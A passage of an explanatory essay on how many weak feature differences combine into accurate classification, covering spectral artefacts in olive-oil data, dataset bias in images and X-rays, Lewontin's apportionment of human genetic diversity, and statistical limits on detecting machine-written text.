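In the control experiment, both classes had the same distribution, with 100 pixels per spectrum and a peak width of 7. Four classifiers scored between 50% and 54% in cross-validation. The top score, from logistic regression, is slightly higher than chance would usually produce with at least 1,000 spectra, but no classifier did usefully better than guessing. High dimension can't create a difference between the classes, so accuracy well above chance on new cases requires some real difference, chemical or otherwise.

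In the second test, the peaks were 7 wide in one class and 9 wide in the other. Accuracy rose with the number of pixels, which ranged from 5 to 10,000, and logistic regression and random forests came close to 100%. Michelucci and Venturini take this as an example of dimension turning a weak signal in each pixel into a highly separable one. However, these spectra contain no noise, and their classes were perfectly separable from the start. For a peak with centre c and width w, the intensity L at position x satisfies

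1/L = 1 + 4(x − c)²/w²

The width w can be calculated exactly from three equally spaced pixels a distance h apart. The sum of 1/L at the outer two, minus twice its value at the middle one, is 8h²/w², which does not depend on the centre c. Three pixels are therefore enough to identify the class with certainty. Even the smallest spectra had five, so the Bayes error was zero throughout. Extra pixels made a good rule easier for standard classifiers to find.

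In the third test, both classes had the same peaks, but the added noise had a mean of 0 in one class and 0.01 in the other. Random forests approached 100% accuracy with a few tens of pixels, nearest neighbours levelled off at 93–95%, logistic regression climbed towards 100%, and a single decision tree stayed near 80%. Michelucci and Venturini call the offset "tiny", and it was only 1% of the peak's height, but it equalled the noise's standard deviation, so the per-feature difference δ was 1. Without the peak, ten pixels would allow 94% accuracy and fifty would allow 99.98%. An offset of 0.001, a tenth of the noise's standard deviation, would better illustrate how a small difference adds up.

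### The olive oils

The real data came from a small, cheap sensor that shines a violet lamp (395 nm) on a vial of olive oil and records the oil's fluorescence across 1,024 pixels. The oils were extra virgin, virgin or lampante (the lowest grade). Their strongest signal is red light from chlorophyll, peaking near 678 nm. Michelucci and Venturini removed the region from 380 to 420 nm, which contains scattered lamp light. Lampante oil absorbs much of that light, so the region would have made it easy to recognise.

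They give the total number of oils as 24, but their class sizes of 12, 8 and 7 add up to 27. Venturini, Sperti and colleagues measured 27 oils in *Exploration of Spanish Olive Oil Quality with a Miniaturized Low-Cost Fluorescence Sensor* (2021) and released data for 24, in classes of 10, 8 and 6, in *Dataset of Fluorescence Spectra and Chemical Parameters of Olive Oils* (2023). The accuracies for always answering "extra virgin" fit the larger set. They are 63% against lampante (12 out of 19) and 60% against virgin (12 out of 20), whereas the smaller set would give 56% against virgin (10 out of 18).

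The classifier was a random forest of 100 trees. Michelucci and Venturini tested it by leaving out one case at a time, and they write that this measures performance on unseen oils. The main results were:

| Data given to the random forest | Extra virgin or lampante | Extra virgin or virgin |
|---|---|---|
| None (always answer "extra virgin") | 63% | 60% |
| Full spectrum without scattered light | 90% | 80% |
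| All pixels, same shuffle for every spectrum | 82% | 81% |
| All pixels, different shuffle for each spectrum | about 60% | about 60% |
| Pixels 0–400 | about 80% | about 80% |
| 15–20 random pixels from the first 50 | above 85% | above 85% |

In 2021, Venturini and colleagues used a random forest to classify the same kind of spectra into three classes at once, with 100% accuracy. But they took 20 spectra of each oil and split all 540 at random, so practically every test spectrum had others from the same oil in the training set, which is the leak described in the previous section. Unlike in the later experiment, they also normalised the spectra and kept the scattered light, but the forest's ability to recognise individual oils probably explains much of the later drop from 100%.

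With only about 20 oils in each comparison, the accuracies are uncertain. Getting 16 out of 20 right gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 56% to 94%, which includes the 60% that comes from always answering "extra virgin". Michelucci and Venturini repeated the test with 20 random subsets of pixels, but their error bars show the variation between subsets, not the uncertainty from having so few oils. The two comparisons also share the same 12 extra virgin oils, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the oils were all different.

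An accuracy of 80% is also far from the perfect separation in the theory. The distributions might still overlap very little, because 20 oils are too few to learn a complicated rule from, but the result isn't evidence that they do.

### Is the background really empty?

Michelucci and Venturini describe pixels 0–400 as chemically empty, but their own account of the spectrum supports this only for wavelengths below 380 nm, or roughly the first 93 pixels. The wavelength formula published by Venturini and colleagues puts pixel 400 at about 522 nm, and Michelucci and Venturini write that the region from 420 to 630 nm contains weak fluorescence, mainly from oxidation products.

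The test with 15–20 pixels avoids this problem because it takes them only from the first 50, which cover 338 to 360 nm. It is the best evidence in the paper that the background can predict the grade, but it is poor evidence for an effect of high dimension because 20 features are very few. If the pixels were independent Gaussian features with equal differences, 85% accuracy from 20 of them would require a difference of almost half a standard deviation in each. The spectrometer also blurs light over 16 nm, or about 36 pixels, so any light that reaches this region produces nearly the same pattern in neighbouring pixels. A simpler explanation is that the overall background level differs between the grades, and that averaging a few pixels measures it well enough.

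This difference could still come from the oil. Some light inside a spectrometer strays onto the wrong pixels, and the amount depends on how much light the oil absorbs and emits. Removing the pixels from 380 to 420 nm doesn't remove the stray light that reaches other pixels. A classifier that used this light would be using a property of the oil in an unplanned way.

The other possibility is drift. The raw spectra include the detector's dark signal, the counts it records without light, which can change as the detector warms up. Venturini and colleagues measured all the oils on one day but don't say in what order. The public data contain only one dark recording, which isn't enough to check for drift.

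The sample numbers show how much the measuring order could matter. In the public data, numbers 3 to 8 are all virgin oils, and the seven from 19 to 47 are all extra virgin. If the team measured the oils in numerical order, a classifier that gave each oil the label of the one measured just before it would be right for 12 out of 15 oils when comparing extra virgin with lampante, and 12 out of 17 when comparing extra virgin with virgin. Slow drift alone could therefore produce accuracies of about 70% to 80%. Nobody has shown that this happened, but a random measuring order would have made it much less likely.

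### What the shuffles and importance maps test

Michelucci and Venturini offer two shuffling experiments as proof that the classifier doesn't rely on chemical features of the spectra. In one, they shuffled the pixels of every spectrum into the same random order. Accuracy stayed at 82% and 81%. They argue that because a peak "cannot exist in a shuffled vector", the classifier must be using something else.

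But a random forest does not use the order of the features. Each tree splits the data by rules such as whether feature 700 is above 5,000, and if the shuffle moves the chlorophyll intensity from column 700 to column 12, the tree can apply the same rule to column 12. The shuffle keeps all the peak intensities, so the accuracy has to stay the same, apart from the effect of random choices made in growing the trees, whether the forest uses chlorophyll or detector noise. The fall from 90% to 82% for lampante oil, which amounts to one or two oils, must come from those random choices or from some other difference between the runs. The test would be more informative for a convolutional neural network, which uses patterns in neighbouring pixels.

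In the other experiment, they shuffled the pixels of each spectrum in a different order, and accuracy fell to about 60%. They conclude that the classifier had relied on differences in covariance, because this shuffle destroys the covariance between pixels. But it also destroys the average value of each pixel. After the shuffle, column 700 contains a chlorophyll intensity for one oil and a background value for the next, so a classifier that relied only on the height of the chlorophyll peak would also fail.

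A better test for covariance is to shuffle each pixel's values separately among oils of the same grade. This keeps each pixel's mean and variance within each grade but removes the links between pixels. A classifier trained on the original spectra should do worse on the shuffled ones if it depends on covariance, but should stay about as accurate if it uses only the separate pixel values.

Michelucci and Venturini also mapped which pixels mattered using SHAP, a method that divides the credit for each prediction among the features. In the maps for 400-pixel windows, pixels 0–400 received as much credit as the main peaks, or more. They take this as a sign that the classifier relies more on the background than on the chemistry. But they trained a separate forest for each window, so the forest for pixels 0–400 had no access to the chlorophyll peak, and SHAP could divide the credit only among the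 pixels in that window. Testing which pixels a classifier relies on most would require training it on the full spectrum. Even then, SHAP explains predictions whether or not they are correct, so some pixels can receive a lot of credit even when the forest has merely fitted noise.

### Artefacts in other measurements

Nobody seems to have published a reply to Michelucci and Venturini yet. Independent evidence supports the narrower claim that measurement artefacts can predict the label, and some of it is much stronger than the olive-oil data.

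The best-documented case began in 2002, when Emanuel Petricoin and colleagues reported in *The Lancet* that they could detect ovarian cancer almost perfectly from blood serum. They used mass spectrometry, which sorts molecules by the ratio of mass to electric charge. Sorace and Zhan (2003) were among the first to find signs of a non-biological cause in spectra from the same research programme. Baggerly, Coombes and Morris (2007), in *Bias, Randomization, and Ovarian Proteomic Data*, review the evidence:

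- In one data set, the intensities at just two mass-to-charge values, 2.79 and 245.2, separated the cancer samples from the healthy ones perfectly. Both lie in regions where the instrument is unstable, and 2.79 is far below the mass of even a single amino acid.
- In the same data set, 18 values chosen at random gave near-perfect separation.
- Another team had selected 18 values in an earlier data set and found that they also separated the classes in this one. But for 13 of the 18, the direction was reversed, so that a value higher in cancer samples in one set was higher in healthy samples in the other.
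- In a later experiment with a better instrument, all the healthy samples ran before all the cancer samples, and a machine breakdown mostly affected the later ones.

The original team replied that it had randomised the samples in the data set with the two suspicious values, and that the low-mass region might contain real but unfamiliar biology. Baggerly and colleagues pointed out that the team's own website said the samples "were not randomized". For the later experiment, the team said that it had planned the running order and never claimed to randomise it. The spectra may still contain traces of cancer, but because the disease and the processing varied together, we can't tell from the data which one the classifiers detected.

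Two values were enough for an artefact to give perfect accuracy here. High dimension still matters because it gives artefacts more places to appear and makes them harder to notice by eye.

A widely used gas-sensor data set provides an even clearer example. It records how an array of sensors in a wind tunnel responds to different gases, which enter the tunnel 20 seconds after each recording starts. *Drift in a Popular Metal Oxide Sensor Dataset Reveals Limitations* (2021) shows that the gas can already be identified from the readings at time zero. The sensors drifted during the experiment, and the choice of gas also varied with time, so the gas could be predicted from the starting level. Subtracting this level only partly fixed the problem, because short-term drift also differed between gases.

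Near-infrared spectra of edible insects can differ substantially between ordinary batches. In *Batch-Invariant Spectral Intelligence for Robust and Explainable Insect Authentication*, Babor, Rossi and colleagues (2026) measured 2,700 spectra, each with 136 wavelengths, from three insect species in three batches bought weeks apart. A simple linear classifier identified the batch 95% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. This figure may overstate how much the spectra in a batch have in common. The 2,700 spectra came from 54 preparations, and random cross-validation let the classifier match test spectra to training spectra from the same preparation.

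Each batch contained the same number of spectra from each species, so knowing the batch gave no clue to the species. Even so, standard classifiers trained on two batches and tested on the third identified the species correctly only 66–81% of the time. Babor and colleagues then processed the spectra in a way chosen to make the training batches hard to tell apart. The linear classifier's accuracy in identifying the batch fell to about 44%, and the best standard method's accuracy in identifying the species rose from 81% to 89%. Their own neural network reached 93% on the species. The batches were also measured on different days, so the researchers can't separate differences in the insects from differences in the instrument.

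### Controls against measurement shortcuts

A difference that predicts the label in the data at hand but has nothing to do with the property of interest is a *shortcut*. Michelucci and Venturini recommend several controls against shortcuts in spectra, which remain useful whatever one thinks of their theory:

| Control | What it can do | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Measure samples from all classes in random order | Keeps drift from lining up with the classes | Differences that arrive with the samples, such as how long each class was in storage |
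| Leave out whole sessions or instruments for testing | Detects shortcuts that work only in some sessions or on some instruments | A shortcut that every session repeats, such as always measuring healthy samples first |
| Test regions that should contain no signal | Detects differences in the background | Artefacts that affect only the signal, such as a lamp that gets dimmer |
| Correct or equalise the background | Shows how far accuracy depends on its level or spread | Other differences, such as the background's shape |

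Randomising is the only one of these that deals with drift before it becomes a shortcut, and it has to happen before the measurements. With only 20 samples, a random order can still put most of one class first. It is safer to divide the day into short blocks that each include every class, and randomise the order within each block.

When researchers leave out a session, they have to test the finished rule on it without changing the weights or cutoff. In the ovarian-cancer data, the list of 18 values seemed to carry over from one experiment to another, but in a rule with fixed weights, 13 of the weights would have had the wrong sign. Repeated measurements within a session can cause the leak described in the previous section, so *Transformer-Based Classification of Bacterial Raman Spectra with LOOCV* (2026) holds out whole replicates. For medical data, *Machine Learning for Biomedical Raman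 Spectroscopy* (2026) recommends splitting the data by patient and testing on external data, and notes that leakage is still common in the field.

Signal-free tests are easy to run because they need no new measurements. *All I Hear is Noise* (2026), a study of clinical speech recordings, cites a similar test in which covering the lungs in chest X-rays made no difference to how well some models recognised COVID-19. A positive result needs a follow-up, since the supposedly signal-free region may contain an unexpected signal, such as stray light that depends on the oil. For the olive-oil sensor, one could measure an empty vial between oils. If its background changed during the day in the same way as the oils' background, the instrument would be the cause.

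A negative result from a few samples doesn't rule out a strong shortcut. If a classifier gets 12 of 20 oils right from the background alone, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy runs from about 36% to 81%.

Even if the background predicts the class, a classifier trained on the full spectrum may not use it. One test is to train on full spectra and then randomly swap the background pixels between test samples. If accuracy hardly changes, the classifier doesn't rely on the background.

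Equalising the background can also go wrong. A common method, which Michelucci and Venturini suggest, subtracts each spectrum's mean and divides by its standard deviation. Suppose a spectrum has 1,000 pixels, with a flat-topped peak covering 100 of them and zeros everywhere else. The method gives every empty pixel the value −0.33, whatever the peak's height. If the peak covers 200 pixels, the value is −0.50. The values of the empty pixels therefore depend on the peak's width, and a signal-free test on them would give a false alarm. Normalising the signal-free region using only its own pixels avoids this.

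## How easily are real image collections and human populations told apart?

Photographs, like spectra, contain traces of how people collected and processed them. To test this, Torralba and Efros (2011), in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, trained a linear classifier to identify which of 12 object-recognition collections an image came from, using 1,000 images from each. It was right for 39% of new images, compared with 8% for guessing.

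Some of this is unsurprising, because some collections held mostly street scenes and others mostly single objects. But when Torralba and Efros cropped the images to show only cars, a classifier still identified which of five collections an image came from 61% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. One collection had mostly side views, for instance, and another had many racing cars. Such differences also hurt object recognition. Classifiers trained to find images with cars scored 53% on average precision (a measure of how well they rank the right images first) when tested on the collection they were trained on, and 27.5% on the others.

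### The game with modern networks

Researchers then spent a decade building larger and more varied collections. *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias* (Liu and He, 2024) repeated the game with six of them. Its main test used YFCC (photos from Flickr), CC (captioned images from across the internet) and DataComp (captioned images from Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages). After training on a million images from each collection, a neural network identified the source of 84.7% of new images, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Even a network with only 7,000 adjustable numbers reached 72.4%.

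Twenty machine-learning researchers tried the same task on 100 images each. They could browse the labelled training images for as long as they liked, but averaged only 45.4% accuracy.

Liu and He also tested all 20 combinations of three of the six collections, and accuracy was above 80% in 16 of them. Accuracy was 63% to 72% in the other four, which are the only combinations that include both DataComp and LAION. Both of these collections come from Common Crawl. A classifier that always recognised the third collection but guessed between these two would score 67%. Large collections are therefore not always easy to distinguish, and a shared source seems to matter a great deal.

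As a control, Liu and He drew three artificial datasets from YFCC alone. With 10,000 images in each, a network could learn every training label but classified only about 33% of new images correctly. The 84.7% accuracy therefore reflects real differences between the collections.

### Which differences do the networks use?

To find out, Zeng, Yin and Liu (2024), in *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets*, removed most of the information from the images and trained a new network on what remained. They used the same three collections, with shorter training:

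| What the network received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full images | 82% |
| Images cut into small patches, in shuffled order | 80–81% |
| Fine detail only | 79% |
| Images compressed and rebuilt by another network | 77% |
| Outlines of objects | 73% |
| Coarse structure only | 70% |
| A written caption | 64–66% |
| Boxes labelled with object names | 62% |
| Individual pixels in shuffled order | 52–59% |
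| The average colour | 49% |
| Nothing (guessing) | 33% |

No single cue explains the result. Captions without colours or textures still provide about two thirds of the network's advantage over guessing. YFCC has more outdoor scenes and groups of people, while DataComp has more products on plain backgrounds. Colour also helps, mainly because YFCC's photos are darker.

Zeng and colleagues also gave the network two kinds of information at once. The third column below is a rough Gaussian estimate of the accuracy if the two cues were independent and the three collections equally far apart:

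| Cues combined | Accuracy of each alone | Expected if independent | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled pixels and object boxes | 52%, 62% | about 67% | 69% |
| Shuffled pixels and outlines | 52%, 73% | about 76% | 74% |
| Object boxes and outlines | 62%, 73% | about 80% | 73% |

Colour and objects together help tell image collections apart roughly as well as two independent cues would. Adding labelled boxes to outlines doesn't help, presumably because both describe mostly the same content.

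In *What Are We Really Measuring?*, Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026) argue that the main cue is the images' original size, not their content. The collections have different mixes of sizes, and resizing every image to 224 by 224 pixels leaves traces that depend on the original size. They gave trained networks 1,000 meaningless computer-generated textures of 100 by 100 pixels, a common size in DataComp, and the networks assigned 75–83% of them to DataComp. With textures of 640 by 640 pixels, a common size in CC, the networks assigned 49–57% to CC.

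This is good evidence that the networks respond to size, but other experiments in the paper are less clear. When Saleknia and Sabokrou shrank the images to 112 by 112 pixels and then enlarged them, accuracy fell from 84–87% to 68–72%, but shrinking also destroys real detail. Liu and He had shrunk images further, to 64 by 64, and still got 78%, though with a hundred times as many training images.

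Saleknia and Sabokrou also isolated the detail that resizing destroys by subtracting a shrunken and re-enlarged copy of each image from the original. Networks trained only on these residues reached 88–89% accuracy, higher than networks trained on the full images. But the residues contain the edges of objects as well as traces of resizing, and Zeng and colleagues reached 73% using outlines alone.

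They prefer to measure content by grouping the images without labels and checking whether the groups match the collections. With features from DINOv2, a network trained on unlabelled images, the groups matched the right collection only 47% of the time. A linear classifier trained with labels on the same features reached 67%. Grouping could score low even if the collections differed substantially in content, because an unsupervised method picks out the largest divisions in the data, and these may have little to do with the source. The 67% also reflects more than content, since the same kind of classifier could tell original images from artificially sharpened copies 77% of the time.

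Features like these often retain information about how an image was processed. Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025), in *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, examined 47 networks that turn images into lists of features. With features from some networks, a linear classifier could identify how strongly an image had been compressed, sharpened or resized, each with over 80% accuracy. With some, it could also identify the camera's manufacturer more than 30% of the time when 95% of the image was hidden, compared with 11% for guessing.

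Captions show that the collections differ in content, and the artificial textures show that networks also use traces of image size. It is unclear how much each contributes to the 85%, because a network without one cue can use another.

### X-rays and mammograms

Medical image collections vary less in content, but they can be even easier to tell apart. *Understanding Dataset Bias in Medical Imaging* (Dack and Dai, 2025) compared four large public collections of chest X-rays. Dack and Dai converted all the images to the same size and file format, covered the upper corners, where markers often appear, and kept each patient's images together in either the training or the test set. Their best network identified the source with an F1 score of 99% (close to accuracy here), compared with 25% for guessing. It still scored 94% on images of only 32 by 32 pixels.

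With everything except the heart and lungs blacked out, the score was again 99%. Shuffling patches of the image left the score at 96–98%, but shuffling individual pixels reduced it to 58–63%. Pixel shuffling preserves every brightness value but destroys texture, so brightness alone explains part of the result and local texture explains much of the rest.

Dack and Dai conclude that anatomy is largely irrelevant, although a network given only the outlines of organs scored 89%. Software drew those outlines and may draw them differently on images with different contrast, so they could reflect differences in imaging equipment as well as in anatomy.

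Hajishafiezahramini, Hamilton and colleagues (2026), in *Dataset-Origin Signatures and Shortcut Learning in Screening Mammography AI*, show how such differences can make a classifier perform worse. They trained a classifier to find suspicious mammograms from a screening programme in Newfoundland and Labrador, then added abnormal cases from two other collections. The original classifier ranked a randomly chosen suspicious exam above a randomly chosen normal one 74% of the time. With the extra cases, this fell to 62–64%.

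In a separate test, the same image features separated the three collections almost perfectly, even after identical processing. All the normal training images came from Newfoundland and Labrador, so a classifier could learn to label images from elsewhere as abnormal. That shortcut doesn't help when all the test images come from Newfoundland and Labrador.

### Lewontin's apportionment

Long before these experiments, geneticists had discussed how small differences add up. A *locus* is a position in the genome, and the versions of DNA found there are *alleles*. Suppose a locus has two alleles, and the first makes up 45% of the copies in population A and 55% in population B. Two random copies from the same population differ with probability 2 × 0.45 × 0.55, or 49.5%. Two random copies from an equal mix of the populations differ with probability 50%. By this measure, 99% of the diversity lies within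 the populations and 1% between them.

Lewontin's 1972 calculation was similar but used a different measure of diversity. *Celebrating 50 years since Lewontin's apportionment of human diversity* describes his data as 17 genetic systems that laboratories could detect through differences in proteins. He grouped the world's populations into seven "races" and found that 85.4% of the diversity lay within populations and 6.3% between races, as *Diversity and its causes* reports. The remaining 8.3% lay between populations of the same race.

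Lewontin's groups were partly a matter of choice. *The background and legacy of Lewontin's apportionment of human genetic diversity* quotes his remark that "the boundary line must be arbitrary". He gave the populations equal weight, which should have favoured finding differences between groups, but he still found that most diversity lay within groups.

The statistician and geneticist A. W. F. Edwards replied in a 2003 paper on "Lewontin's fallacy". He accepted these figures but objected that Lewontin had averaged over individual loci, while a classifier can use many loci together.

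In the example above, suppose there are many independent loci, each with the same gap of ten percentage points. For each person, count the copies of the alleles that are more common in B. Everyone has two copies per locus, so with L loci the average counts differ by 0.2L, and the standard deviation within each population is about √(0.495L). This is the δ√d rule again, with δ = 0.28. The last column concerns a different question, namely how often two people from different populations are more alike than two from the same one:

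| Loci | Accuracy of the count | Pair from different populations is more alike |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 49% |
| 10 | 67% | 47% |
| 100 | 92% | 42% |
| 300 | 99.3% | 36% |
| 1,000 | above 99.999% | 25% |
| 10,000 | above 99.999% | 1.7% |

With 300 loci, counting almost always identifies the population, even though 99% of the diversity at every locus lies within populations.

### How often are people from different populations more alike?

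The last column gives the probability that two people from different populations differ less than two people from the same population, with ties counting as half. The difference between two people is found by adding up, over all loci, the difference in their numbers of copies of the allele.

As the number of loci grows, comparing pairs of people improves much more slowly than classification, because the total difference between two people includes all the ordinary variation between individuals. At each locus, two people from different populations differ by an average of 0.765 allele copies, and two from the same population by 0.745, a gap of only 0.02. The classifier instead uses the population averages to decide which allele counts as evidence for population B. Comparing pairs takes about 44 times as many loci to reach the same error rate.

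David Witherspoon and colleagues studied this probability, which they called ω, in real populations in 2007. For three distinct populations, it was about 30% with 10 loci, 20% with 100 and 10% with 1,000. These figures are lower than those in the example because many real gaps are larger than ten percentage points. Witherspoon and colleagues also found that 100 loci could be enough to classify individuals accurately even while ω was still substantial.

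They reported that, with many thousands of loci, people from "geographically separated populations" were never more alike than people from the same population. *On the Apportionment of Population Structure* notes that this depends on what "geographically separated" means. It found no overlap between samples of Adygei, from the Caucasus, and Uygurs, from western China. But it found some overlap between Maya and Surui, two Indigenous peoples of the Americas, even though F_ST, a standard measure of the difference between populations, was four times as high for that pair. Overlap can persist when one population is much more varied than the other, as in the earlier example of two Gaussian classes with different spreads.

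### What accurate assignment leaves open

Two populations can be easy to tell apart genetically and still differ little in any particular trait. Suppose a trait depends equally on 100 of the loci in the example, and at each locus the allele that raises the trait is equally likely to be more common in A or in B. Most of the differences in allele frequency then cancel. The populations' average genetic values for the trait typically differ by only about 0.28 standard deviations, so guessing someone's population from the trait would be right about 56% of the time. The result is the same for a trait that depends on 10,000 loci, even though those loci would identify the population almost without error.

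The gaps may not cancel if natural selection has pushed many of them in the same direction. Skin colour varies between regions far more than a typical locus does, so it is a poor guide to the rest of the genome.

The labels also fit some people badly. Someone with one parent from each population has an expected count halfway between the two averages. Measuring more loci makes it clearer that this person has mixed ancestry, but it doesn't make either label correct.

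Populations that change gradually from place to place cause a similar problem. For example, people might be spread evenly along a road, with the frequency of each allele rising steadily from 45% at one end to 55% at the other. If we label each half of the road as a separate population, we can assign only 84% of people correctly using 300 loci, compared with 99.3% for two populations that really are separate. Reaching 99% takes about 80,000 loci instead of 270. Most errors occur near the border, where people with different labels have almost the same allele frequencies. Even perfect accuracy would show only that we can use the loci to locate people along the road, not that the border is natural.

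### Many weak cues or a few strong ones

Genetic loci come close to the simple model of many weak, nearly independent features. Loci far apart are nearly independent within a well-mixed population, but neighbouring loci tend to be inherited together, so the genome provides less evidence than the same number of independent variants would. Most loci also show no sharp boundary between populations. *A variant-centric perspective on geographic patterns of human allele frequency variation* compared pairs of people and found that, in the pairs it shows, 54–76% of the variants that differed between the two people were widespread around the world.

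The number of loci therefore has a large effect on what a study finds. *FSTruct* notes that programs that look for groups without population labels find no structure when there are few loci. With more loci, people from two populations can fall into two distinct clusters.

The same accuracy can also come from one strong feature. The table compares the 300 loci with an imaginary data set in which one feature differs by 4.9 standard deviations and the other 299 are useless:

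| Features used | 300 weak features | One strong feature, 299 useless |
|---|---|---|
| All 300 | 99.3% | 99.3% |
| The best one | 55% | 99.3% |
| All except the best one | 99.3% | 50% |
| A random half | 96% | 75% on average |

Deleting features would therefore reveal the difference here, but deleting pixels from a photograph may not. If one collection is darker, each pixel is slightly darker on average, and a random half of them still shows it. The pixels then look like thousands of weak features, although their differences have a single cause. A better test is to equalise the brightness of all the images, or remove some other property from all the pixels, and then train a new classifier.

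The experiments on web photographs suggest a case between the two extremes. An image of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours contains about 150,000 numbers, but networks identify its source only about 85% of the time, far less often than 300 independent loci identify a population in the example. Average colour alone, which is three numbers, gives 49%. Zeng and colleagues got 52% by adding up yes/no clues about which of 1,000 kinds of object were present. The collections seem to differ in several moderately strong ways that partly overlap, so removing any one of them lowers accuracy without reducing it to chance.

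## Can machine-written text be recognised by adding up small differences?

A single word, like a single position in the genome, is weak evidence of its source. People and computer programs both write "however", though perhaps not equally often, and a page contains hundreds of such clues. But words depend on one another far more than distant positions in the genome do. After "on the other", people and programs are both likely to write "hand", so that word adds almost no evidence.

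### Evidence per word

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write one word at a time and choose each word with probabilities that depend on the words so far. (Strictly, they use *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words.) In principle, we can describe human writing in the same way. Let M be the machine's distribution over texts and H the human one. The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its words, each given the words before it, so the log-likelihood ratio is a sum:

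log [M(text) / H(text)] = Σ log [M(wordᵢ | earlier words) / H(wordᵢ | earlier words)]

This equation is exact no matter how strongly the words depend on each other. In machine-written text, the average of each term is the *relative entropy* between the two next-word distributions, which is never negative and is zero only when they are identical. The expected evidence therefore can't shrink as the text gets longer.

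With natural logarithms, the unit of evidence is the *nat*, and one nat multiplies the odds by about 2.7. Suppose machine-written text provides an average of 0.01 nats per word. If the total follows a bell curve in each class, the classes are D = √(2 × total evidence) standard deviations apart, and the best accuracy is again Φ(D/2). The last column starts from a 1% chance that a machine wrote the text and adds the average evidence:

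| Words | Average evidence | Likelihood ratio | Best accuracy | Chance of machine authorship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 nats | 1.01 to 1 | 53% | 1.0% |
| 100 | 1 nat | 2.7 to 1 | 76% | 2.7% |
| 1,000 | 10 nats | 22,000 to 1 | 98.7% | 99.6% |

The evidence can level off as a text gets longer. Suppose every writer chooses a formal or an informal style before writing. Machines choose the formal style 60% of the time and people 40%, and within each style they write identically. A longer text makes the style clearer, but the accuracy of telling machines from people never exceeds 60%, and the expected evidence never exceeds about 0.08 nats in total.

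An average can also hide large differences between texts. If half of all texts are recipes, which people and machines write identically, and the other half provide 0.02 nats per word, the average is still 0.01 nats. But the best accuracy at 1,000 words is 75%, and more words hardly raise it. Schnell (2026) points out in *Who Wrote This?* that extra text can't make the best possible detector worse, but that its error approaches zero only under further assumptions about how the two kinds of writing differ.

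### A limit on every detector, and a reply

In 2023 two groups of researchers at the University of Maryland seemed to reach opposite conclusions about detection. Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, proved an upper limit on any detector's AUROC, the probability that it scores a random machine text above a random human one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. If TV is the total variation distance between machine and human texts, then

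AUROC ≤ ½ + TV − TV²/2

At any cutoff, the share of machine texts that a detector flags is at most the share of human texts it flags plus TV, and never more than 1. Averaging this limit over all false-alarm rates from 0 to 1 proves the formula. A TV of 0.2 allows an AUROC of at most 0.68. Catching 90% of machine texts with 1% false alarms requires a TV of at least 0.89.

Sadasivan and colleagues expected detection to get harder as better models came closer to human writing. In their experiments, text from larger versions of GPT-2, an early language model, was closer to human text. But to measure the distance, they sorted the model's tokens into five groups, which discards most of the evidence that could tell the two kinds of text apart.

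Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, replied that a detector may have many samples from one source, such as all the posts from one account. If the samples are independent and each has the same two possible distributions, m and h, the distance for n samples is

TVₙ = 1 − exp(−nC + o(n))

Here o(n) stands for terms that become negligible compared with n as n grows. C is the *Chernoff information*, which is −log of the smallest value of Σ m(s)^α h(s)^(1−α) for α between 0 and 1. At α = ½ the sum is the Hellinger affinity. If m and h differ, C is positive, so the distance approaches 1 as n grows.

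Both results are true because they measure different distances. Sadasivan and colleagues use the distance for everything the detector receives, while Chakraborty and colleagues start from the distance for one sample and work out how it grows. The growing distance can go straight into the original formula. The table does this for Gaussian evidence scores with a distance of 0.1 for one sample:

| Independent samples | Total variation distance | Upper limit on AUROC | AUROC of the best detector |
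|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| 10 | 0.31 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| 100 | 0.79 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| 500 | 0.995 | above 0.999 | above 0.999 |

Chakraborty and colleagues also give the number of samples for a target AUROC of A, when the distance for one sample is δ. It is of the order of

n = (1/δ²) log(1/(1 − A))

They present this as the number of samples required, but their proof is about how many are enough. They also treat the upper limit on AUROC as the best detector's AUROC, which the table shows is wrong in general. The best detector's AUROC is always at least (1 + TV)/2, and using this lower limit instead shows that (2/δ²) ln(1/(1 − A)) samples are always enough. For δ = 0.1 and A = 0.99, this is about 920 samples. About 170 are enough for the Gaussian pair in the table. If one source used some word in a tenth of its samples and the other never used it, 38 would be enough.

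The remaining disagreement is about independence. Sadasivan and colleagues object that sentences in a document are often correlated, and that a teacher can't ask a student for several essays to check one assignment. Chakraborty and colleagues do have a version of their result for dependent sentences. It assumes that a text divides into independent topics, and that within a topic the expected value of each sentence (treated as a number) is ρ times the average of the earlier ones plus 1 − ρ times its own mean. The proof works only if the dependence is weak. With ten sentences per topic and δ = 0.1, ρ must be below about 0.056, however many topics the text has. If the dependence is stronger, one can count each topic as a single sample, but a text of 100 sentences then provides only ten samples.

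Their experiments support the effect of length, some more strongly than others. OpenAI's pretrained detectors improved from an AUROC of about 0.5 to about 0.9 as the passages got longer. In another experiment, the estimated AUROC of the best detector rose from 0.58 for single words to 0.97 for six-word sequences. That estimate came from about 500 passages per class. Most six-word sequences occur only once in a sample that small, so two sets of human passages would probably look almost as different.

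### Which model wrote it?

Telling language models apart is an easier problem to study, because researchers can generate as much labelled text as they like. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, adapted the game of guessing which collection an image came from. They gave the same prompts to five chat models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3) and trained a neural network on 10,000 responses from each. It identified the source of 97.1% of new responses. They then altered the responses in various ways and trained a new classifier each time:

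| What the classifier received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full responses | 97.1% |
| Words without punctuation or formatting | 95.1% |
| Responses translated into Chinese | 91.8% |
| Responses paraphrased by another model | 91.4% |
| Words in random order | 88.9% |
| Formatting only (headings, lists, bold) | 73.1% |
| One-paragraph summaries | 58.1% |
| Letters in random order | 39.1% |
| Nothing (guessing) | 20% |

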